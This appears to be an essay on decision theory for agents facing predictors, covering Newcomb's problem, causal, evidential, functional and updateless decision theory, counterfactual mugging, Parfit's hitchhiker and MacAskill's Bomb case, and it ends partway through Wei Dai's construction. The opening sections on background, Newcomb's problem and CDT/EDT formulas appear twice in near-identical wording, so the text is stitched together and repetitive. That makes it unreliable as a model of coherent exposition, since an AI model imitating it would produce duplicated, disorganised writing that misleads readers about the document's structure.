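# Policy selection in decision theory for agents that predict one another

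## Background: decisions in front of a predictor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow. The usual method gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, according to how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

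This works well unless the rest of the world reacts to a forecast of the choice, as it often does. An employer makes an offer based on a guess about whether a candidate will be trustworthy, and a program may read another program's source code before dealing with it. In this literature, a predictor is anything whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's choice. An agent that faces a predictor can sometimes do better by choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet, than by choosing the best action in each situation, because the forecast may depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, builds on this idea, but the argument starts from an older puzzle.

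### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the following puzzle, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophy. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this but not the forecast.

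| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column, so it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the state of the world. Dominance looks like a very safe reason to choose an action. Yet almost everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million.

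### Causal and evidential decision theory

Each side of the dispute has its own formula for expected utility. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives both in one notation. Let a be an action, e an outcome with utility u(e), and s a hidden state, meaning a fact that the agent does not know and its action cannot cause. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box.

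Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Its value for an action is

V(a) = Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a).

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects are best in expectation:

V(a) = Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s).

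The expression P(e | a) is the probability of e given a. The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention that sets the action from outside, cutting its links to whatever would normally have produced it. The two formulas differ in one factor, which is P(s | a) in EDT and P(s) in CDT, so only EDT treats the action as evidence about the hidden state. Philosophers have written CDT in several other ways, which agree with this one in ordinary cases.

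Suppose the forecast matches the choice with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is proportional to money. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. The two are equal at p = 0.5005.

| Accuracy of the predictor | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
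| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An EDT agent therefore takes one box whenever it believes the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. The threshold is so close to 50% because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the sure amount. If the prizes are M and T instead of a million and a thousand, the threshold is 1/2 + T/(2M).

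The predictor's accuracy makes no difference in CDT. If the agent assigns probability q to the opaque box being full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for taking both boxes. In it, a friend who helped to fill the boxes has promised to signal which choice will pay more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. An agent that would trust her signal therefore already knows what the signal will be, and can take both boxes without looking at it.

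One-boxers usually answer that their choice must be the rational one because they end up richer than two-boxers. Causal decision theorists do not accept the comparison, because the one-boxers had a full box in front of them before they chose. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer than people in economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. The argument is also circular, because average winnings given a choice are the EDT value of that choice, and someone who rejects EDT has no reason to accept them as the measure of rationality.

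I think the harder case for CDT is the agent that can act before the forecast.

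## Background: decisions in front of a predictor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow. The usual method gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that reflects how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

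This works well as long as the rest of the world does not react to a forecast of the choice, but it often does. An employer makes an offer based on a guess about whether a candidate will prove trustworthy, and a program may read another program's source code before dealing with it. In this literature, a predictor is anything whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's choice. An agent facing a predictor can sometimes do better by choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet, than by choosing the best action in each situation as it comes. This is because the forecast may depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, builds on this idea, but the argument starts from an older puzzle.

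### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the following puzzle, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophy. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this but does not know the forecast.

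| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column. It therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the state of the world, and dominance seems like a very safe reason to choose an action. Yet almost everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1,000,000.

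### Causal and evidential decision theory

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives each side's formula for expected utility in the same notation. Let a be an action, e an outcome with utility u(e), and s a hidden state, meaning a fact that the agent does not know and its action cannot cause. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box.

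Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Its value for an action is

V(a) = Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a).

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects are best in expectation:

V(a) = Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s).

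The expression P(e | a) is the probability of e given a. The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention that sets the action from outside, cutting its links to whatever would normally have produced it. The two formulas differ only in that EDT uses P(s | a) where CDT uses P(s), so only EDT treats the action as evidence about the hidden state.

Suppose the forecast matches the choice with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. The two values are equal at p = 0.5005.

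| Accuracy of the predictor | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An EDT agent therefore takes one box whenever it believes the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. If M is the larger prize (here a million) and T the smaller, sure one (here a thousand), the threshold is 1/2 + T/(2M). It is close to 1/2 here because M is a thousand times T.

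The predictor's accuracy makes no difference to CDT. If the agent assigns probability q to the opaque box being full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, for every q.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for taking both boxes. In it, a friend who helped fill the boxes has promised to signal which choice will pay more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so an agent that would trust her signal already knows what it will be and can take both boxes without seeing it.

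One-boxers usually answer that they end up richer than two-boxers, so two-boxing can't be the rational choice. Causal decision theorists reject this comparison because the successful one-boxers had a full box in front of them before they chose. Business-class passengers are likewise richer than economy passengers, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. The comparison is also circular, because the average winnings given a choice are the EDT value of that choice. Someone who rejects EDT therefore has no reason to accept average winnings as the measure of rationality.

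CDT seems harder to defend when the agent can act before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theorists can accept that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, while still holding that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent that initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty buys the contract, because it values buying and then one-boxing at $700,000, and refusing and two-boxing at $501,000. An EDT agent doesn't buy it, because it expects to take one box anyway.

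EDT also seems to go wrong in some cases. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half the population carries it, and 80% of carriers pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting has a value of 1 and the illness a value of −10. An EDT agent values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2, because petting is a sign of infection, so it abstains. A CDT agent values them at −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten. The CDT agent seems to be right, since abstaining doesn't cure the infection. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent aware of its own urge to pet the kitten already has the evidence, so petting tells it nothing more about whether it is infected. Professional philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem, with 39.0% favouring two boxes and 31.2% favouring one in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

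### Three ways to predict an agent

Newcomb's story leaves open how the predictor forecasts the agent's choice. There are at least three methods, and they connect the forecast to the choice in different ways.

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice by running the agent's program. A commenter on the *Decision Theory FAQ*, a reference post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an engineer who reads the agent's code and test-runs it as often as he likes before filling the boxes. He needs the complete program (for a human, something like a perfect brain scan), the exact input the agent will receive, and enough computing time to finish before the boxes must be ready. The forecast is perfect if the program is deterministic and halts, but if the program uses random numbers that he cannot see, he learns only probabilities.

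When the predictor runs the agent's program, the simulated agent has the same input as the real one and cannot tell which it is. Suppose the agent gives probability r to being the simulation and cares only about the real agent's money. One-boxing then causes a gain of $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and a loss of $1,000 if it is not, so even a CDT agent takes one box if r exceeds 1/1001.

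A predictor can also prove what a program will do without running it. It needs the source code, a set of axioms and rules for reasoning about programs, and a way to search for a proof that the program will output a particular action. If the code performs a calculation lasting a thousand years and then takes one box whatever the result, a short proof can skip the calculation. One proof can also cover infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs can do. However, Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can determine the behaviour of every program, so the search may not find a proof. Any forecast it does produce is only as trustworthy as the axioms.

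The third method is to generalise from similar agents, which requires no access to the agent's workings. The being in Nozick's story has often predicted other people correctly, many of them similar to the person now choosing. This predictor needs a record of past choices and good grounds for thinking that the new agent resembles the old ones. Spouses, employers and parents all predict in this way. They are rarely perfect, but with Newcomb's stakes they need only be right more than 50.05% of the time. The method is weak when an agent reaches an unusual decision by an argument nobody in the record considered. That argument will not change a forecast drawn from the record, whereas a predictor that runs the agent's program will reproduce it.

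### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its twin version

Two agents can also predict each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection dominates cooperation because it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

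Game theorists usually analyse such situations using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. "Strategy" is their word for a policy, and a strategy may include choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. If both players cooperate, either can gain 2 by defecting alone, and if only one cooperates, that player can gain 1 by defecting.

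The other player may also be an exact copy of the agent. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), both players have identical source code and know it, but they can find out what the code does only by deciding. An EDT agent compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. A CDT agent assigns the copy's cooperation a probability p that doesn't depend on its own choice. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is larger for every p, so it defects. The game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, as David Lewis observed in 1979, with the copy's choice in place of the opaque box.

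Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that the CDT calculation is wrong because it includes cases that cannot occur, such as one copy cooperating while the other defects. They accept the calculation if somebody can rewrite one program after the copying. Making that program defect is then correct, because the other program does not change. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate. The definition of Nash equilibrium also allows one player to switch while the other's choice stays fixed, so mutual cooperation between copies is not an equilibrium.

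An EDT agent can cooperate even with an inexact copy of itself. If the other player makes the same choice with probability m, the agent values cooperation at 3m and defection at m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m, so it cooperates when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At m = 90%, it values cooperation at 2.7 and defection at 1.4. The threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the temptation to defect is large relative to the gain from cooperating.

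Choosing a policy does not by itself produce cooperation between copies. The copies observe nothing before they move, so a policy is a single action. MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent that selects the policy with the best physical effects still defects. It cooperates only if it also regards its choice as settling what the copy does.

### Policies, priors and updating

The difference between a policy and an action matters once the agent learns something before it chooses. An action is one of the options open to the agent at a given moment. An observation is whatever information reaches it beforehand. A policy π assigns an action π(o) to every observation o that the agent might make, including those it never does make. The prior is the set of probabilities that the agent holds before it takes in its observations. Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation, replaces the prior probability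 of a state s with its probability given the observation:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) · P(s) / P(o).

A company is deciding whether to drill for oil at a site. Its prior probability of oil is 50%. Drilling earns 100 if there is oil and loses 50 if there is none, and not drilling earns 0. Before deciding, the company runs a test that comes out positive at 80% of sites with oil and at 20% of dry ones. The decision tree therefore has two branches, positive and negative, each with probability 0.5, and the company chooses whether to drill at the end of each.

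After a positive result the company updates its probability of oil to 0.4/0.5 = 80%. Drilling is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, so it drills. After a negative result the probability is 20%, drilling is worth 20 − 40 = −20, and it leaves. The company could instead have compared whole policies before the test, using only its prior:

| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Drill after either result | 25 |
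| Drill only after a positive result | 35 |
| Drill only after a negative result | −10 |
| Never drill | 0 |

The best policy consists of exactly the actions that looked best on each branch. This is no accident of the numbers. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · Σₛ P(s | o) · u(s, π(o)),

and the action chosen after one observation appears only in that observation's term. Making each term as large as possible makes the sum as large as possible. Branches with probability zero are a harmless exception: as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out, choices there do not affect the value of the plan. Peter Hammond proved a more general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* summarises. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule can follow through on whichever plan it judged best at the start.

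Choosing the best action at each step yields the best plan only if the agent's tastes stay the same. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would change what he wanted. The result also depends on what the agent forgets. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), stepwise choice still yields the best plan if all forgetting traces back to the agent forgetting its own earlier actions, but it may not with other kinds of forgetting.

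When a predictor is involved, the best policy can differ from the one an agent gets by choosing the best action after each observation separately, even if the agent has stable tastes and a perfect memory. If someone forecasts the policy and acts on the forecast, the probability of an observation, or the payoff that follows it, may depend on what the agent would do after a different observation. An action can then affect other terms in the expected-utility sum, so the agent can no longer maximise the terms one by one. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor's payment after one result of a coin toss depends on whether the agent would hand over money after the other.

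## When the best policy calls for an action that looks worse

Counterfactual mugging is one of several problems in which an agent would gladly commit to a policy in advance but refuse to carry it out when the time comes.

### Four cases

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor is right 99% of the time. She puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave behind the first box, which holds $1,000. If the agent sees two full boxes, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking only the second yields $1,000,000, so a CDT agent takes both. An EDT agent takes one box in the original problem, but here it takes both, because it can already see the million and its choice gives it no new evidence about the contents.

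Before the prediction, either agent would judge differently. An agent that finds the second box empty will take the $1,000 either way, so the policies differ only in what the agent does when it sees two full boxes. A policy of taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Either agent would therefore pay up to $979,010 before the prediction for a device that stopped it from taking both boxes, but would pay up to $1,000 to get rid of the device once it saw that both were full.

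In a case Derek Parfit devised, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot enforce the promise, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will keep it. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps its money because paying would gain it nothing. An EDT agent keeps it too, since it already knows it is safe. The driver foresees this and usually leaves such agents behind. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

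The difference is again $979,010 because the two problems are the same. Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in the desert gives the payoffs for the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would still pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that the desert story has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

In both of these cases, the agent that pays has already had the benefit, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) it never gets one. An honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet Omega again. Paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent pays.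 Yet the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy if Omega makes mistakes, as long as its predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

A commenter on Nesov's post offered an everyday version. Two lottery tickets remain at $100 each, and one will win $10,000. A friend buys one for you while you are out, it loses, and he asks for his $100. Other commenters agreed that they would owe him the money, though one pointed out that friendship is a reason to pay him that doesn't apply to Omega.

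*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that requires only a shrewd opponent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. If he believes the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q, so he does best by stating his true belief. He cannot see Alice, but he understands how she reasons and can work out her policy.

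| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show either card | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show only a low card | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show only a high card | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show neither card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Suppose Alice draws a low card. Showing it costs her nothing, so she shows it if she follows CDT or EDT. But Bob knows this, so he can infer that any card she hides is high. Before the draw, she would want to commit visibly to showing neither card. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, because Alice gives up 25 cents when her card is low in order to save 75 cents when it is high.

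| Case | Tempting action | Its gain at the time | Gain from the best policy, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | Take both | $1,000 | $979,010 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | $1,000 | $979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Keep the money | $100 | $4,950 |
| Card game, low card | Show the card | 25 cents | 25 cents |

These choices have effects beyond their own branch, unlike the oil company's. The agent's policy changes how likely the agent is to see a full box in the transparent boxes problem, and how likely it is to reach the city in the hitchhiker problem. In counterfactual mugging and the card game, what the agent would do after one observation changes the payoff that follows a different one.

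An agent is dynamically consistent if it never wants in advance to bind itself to a choice other than the one it would make at the time. CDT and EDT agents fail this test in all four cases, but they want to bind themselves at different times. A CDT agent wants to bind itself only while doing so can still change the forecast. If Omega has already examined the agent but has not yet revealed how the coin landed, a CDT agent values a promise to pay at −$50 and declines to make it. An EDT agent still values the promise at $4,950, because making it is evidence that Omega forecast that the agent would pay. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give an extreme example in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If Newcomb's predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent will never want to bind itself to one-boxing after it is born.

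### The argument for carrying out the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. An FDT agent takes one box even when it sees that both are full, and it pays the driver. Their argument from precommitment, spelled out, has three premises:

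1. By the probabilities that the agent held before its observation, the policy containing the costly action has the highest expected utility.
2. A correct decision theory does not leave an agent wanting to bind itself against choices that the same theory will later recommend.
3. If it is rational to be committed to an action, it is rational to carry it out, whether or not the agent ever made the commitment.

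It follows that the agent should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares add that real commitments take foresight and money, and an agent needs neither if it acts as it would have committed to act. They also note that an EDT agent would pay a large sum for a blindfold to avoid seeing the transparent boxes. If the predictor forecasts the blindfolded choice, the blindfold turns the problem back into the original one, where an EDT agent expects $990,000 instead of $11,000. It is strange for an agent to pay so much to avoid true and relevant information. Their main argument, though, is that FDT agents get more of what they want, and that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed the theory.

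### Judging by the prior

Critics accept the calculations but doubt that they measure rationality. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, compares agents that face the same choice. Among agents that see a full second box, those that take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among agents that see an empty one. He also thinks that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, even if a policy of refusing would have made the blackmail unlikely. He writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but the best design would then depend on the environment, since somebody might give FDT agents worse options because they follow FDT.

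Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, not on how it reaches its decisions. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. If someone punishes every agent that acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent does, the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that FDT agent always loses. Schwarz adds that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot control. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes to measure performance by imagining a whole population that had to follow each theory.

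A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging avoids part of this dispute. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Agents that always pay gain $9,900 and agents that always refuse gain nothing, so payers do better even among agents that have seen the same result. But this does not show that the agent should pay in the original case, because an EDT agent may pay here too if it treats its choice as evidence of what it would have done after the other result.

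William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) also asks what FDT agents are supposed to be better at. Abram Demski replied that an agent does best when its policy has the highest expected utility by the prior for the problem. MacAskill objects with the example of a person who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is better by her prior, but she should clearly choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can respond to evidence. By her prior, choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like is a better policy than choosing avocado regardless. This seems to me a complete answer to the sandwich objection, since the oil company's best policy also responded to its test.

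The best policy can still depend heavily on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability n to meeting No-mega and 1 − n to meeting Omega, paying Omega is the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − n) exceeds 10,000 × n, so n must be below about 33%. The agent must therefore take No-mega into account even when it is facing Omega.

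Schwarz's Procreation case is harder to answer. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. But he already exists, so his misery gains him nothing. The recommendation makes sense only if he treats his existence as still depending on his choice.

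### Wanting to be bound

Dynamic consistency is an attractive requirement because we can reasonably doubt a decision theory whose followers would pay to stop following it. Some causal decision theorists nevertheless accept the inconsistency. They hold that the agent applies the same standard before and after the forecast, and reaches different answers because it can influence the forecast only beforehand.

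Dynamic consistency is also not enough to support the argument. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it wherever a predictor had already made its forecast. Nesov's agent hears about the game only after the coin toss, so it never had an earlier wish to bind itself. To cover this case, the premise has to be about what the agent would have wanted if it had considered the game in time, which is a stronger and less obvious assumption.

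An agent can also restore consistency by changing the plan it makes in advance. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) considers statisticians who choose a rule before seeing their data. If they choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, it can prescribe actions that are hard to justify once the data are in. The paper treats this as a fault in the rule and proposes criteria that avoid it. So someone who accepts dynamic consistency still needs a reason to favour the earlier judgement over the later one.

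### From a good commitment to a rational act

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests whether a rational commitment makes it rational to carry out the action. A billionaire will pay an agent $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the agent intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The agent is free to change its mind, and because the money arrives before the time for drinking, drinking can then only make the agent ill. Kavka argued that a rational person would foresee this and so could not form the intention. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that someone who has formed the intention should consider only actions compatible with it, and should therefore drink.

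If an agent could sincerely intend to drink and then change its mind, that would be its best policy. If it cannot, the puzzle resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, because the agent must be willing to drink to get the money. But Gauthier's principle applies only to commitments an agent has made, and Nesov's agent has made none. The argument for paying Omega therefore also requires the claim that a commitment can bind an agent merely because it would have been good to make.

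In MacAskill's Bomb case, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person's choice. If she predicted that the person would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left box. If she predicted the left box, she put nothing in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she explained that she had predicted the right box and had therefore put the bomb in the left one.

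A CDT or EDT agent pays the $100, while an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. If death is as bad as losing L dollars, a policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of L/10²⁴ dollars, which is less than $100 for any L below 10²⁶.

MacAskill says that this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of its situation and of each action's outcome should choose the action with the highest payoff. Taking only one of two visibly full boxes already violates this principle, so Bomb does not add a new kind of violation, but it does show how much an agent can lose through one.

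Demski replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge an agent by how well it does across everything that might happen under that account. An agent whose policy is to take the left box will almost never see a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT, arguing that the agent and the predictor compute the same function. But MacAskill was asking about the rare agent that does see the bomb, and neither reply identifies a benefit to that agent that makes up for its death.

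Another commenter on MacAskill's critique notes that the story does not specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, there is no conflict, because the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when it holds a bomb. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. The commenter thinks this version counts against applying updateless decision theory to humans, who may care more about themselves than about their copies.

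### Treating the question as one about commitment

MacAskill would keep CDT and apply it separately to acts, dispositions and anything else one might evaluate. On this view, it can be right to become the sort of person who pays drivers but still wrong to pay the driver when the time comes. He argues that FDT is an account of which decision procedure to adopt, whereas CDT and EDT are accounts of which acts are right, so it is odd to treat them as rivals.

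A related view is that policy selection belongs to a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational action. An agent can commit today to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It will then act much as an FDT agent does, without having to believe that each of these acts is rational. This seems to me the best way to reconcile the two sides, because it explains why paying can look both wise and foolish. However, it gives an agent that never made the commitment no reason to pay, and it is unclear whether a person could keep such a commitment when facing a real bomb.

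Schwarz instead suggests changing what agents want. A CDT agent that cares about its twin will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in the real world.

### An agent that may be a simulation

A CDT agent that thinks it might be the predictor's simulation can take one box in Newcomb's problem, and in the same way it can make many of the other choices that an agent choosing policies would make. The same reasoning applies to the transparent-box version if the simulation also sees two full boxes.

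In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega simulates the request for $100 only when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears the request is then equally likely to be real or simulated. If it cares about the real agent's money, it values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The agent reaches the same figure as before even though it takes the request into account, because it cannot tell from the request how the coin landed.

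The predictor need not be so accurate. Cooper and colleagues describe one that tosses a coin, fills the box at random after heads and simulates the agent after tails, which makes it right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should then assign to being the simulation. It is 1/4 if the agent keeps the probability of tails at one half and divides it between the two copies that exist after tails. It is 1/3 if the agent gives more weight to tails because there are more copies, which philosophers call thirding. Either probability is enough to make a CDT agent take one box.

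Cooper and colleagues show that, in problems one can model with simulations in this way, a CDT agent that uses a general form of thirding can always settle on the policy that is best in advance. But it may also be able to settle on another policy, because expecting to follow a policy can give the agent reason to follow it. Suppose the simulation in Bomb also sees a bomb. An agent that expects to take the left box will think it is almost certainly the simulation, because a real agent with that policy would hardly ever see a bomb. It can then take the left box to save the real agent $100. An agent that expects to take the right box will think it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and will take the right box to avoid a large risk of death.

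The approach does not work for every predictor. Cooper and colleagues require that a predictor's behavior not jump suddenly as the agent's probabilities of choosing each action change. In some problems with such jumps, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being a copy always allows a CDT agent to choose the best policy. A predictor may also forecast without simulating anyone, as Bob can in the card game. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still think it could be the prediction, since the prediction behaves exactly as it does. But a CDT agent that becomes certain it is the real one will keep its $100, while an updateless agent with the same certainty will still pay.

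## Updateless decision theory and its versions

Wei Dai described an algorithm for an updateless agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and later revised it twice.

### Dai's construction

Dai treats the agent as a program S that can read its own source code. The input X is a string of bits containing all of S's memories and sensory data, and the output Y is its decision. S has to work out what would follow if it returned Y on input X instead of something else.

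If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X will receive Y. This output also determines the output of programs that never call S but always give the same answers, such as a copy of S in a different programming language. The same reasoning covers predictors, because Omega's forecast comes either from running S or from a computation whose result depends logically on what S does. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that runs S, so the physical effects of a decision also follow logically from S's output.

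The designer gives S three things:

- A list of world-programs P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which is a way the world might be.
- A utility function U, which assigns a number to each sequence E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where Eᵢ is a complete record of how Pᵢ runs.
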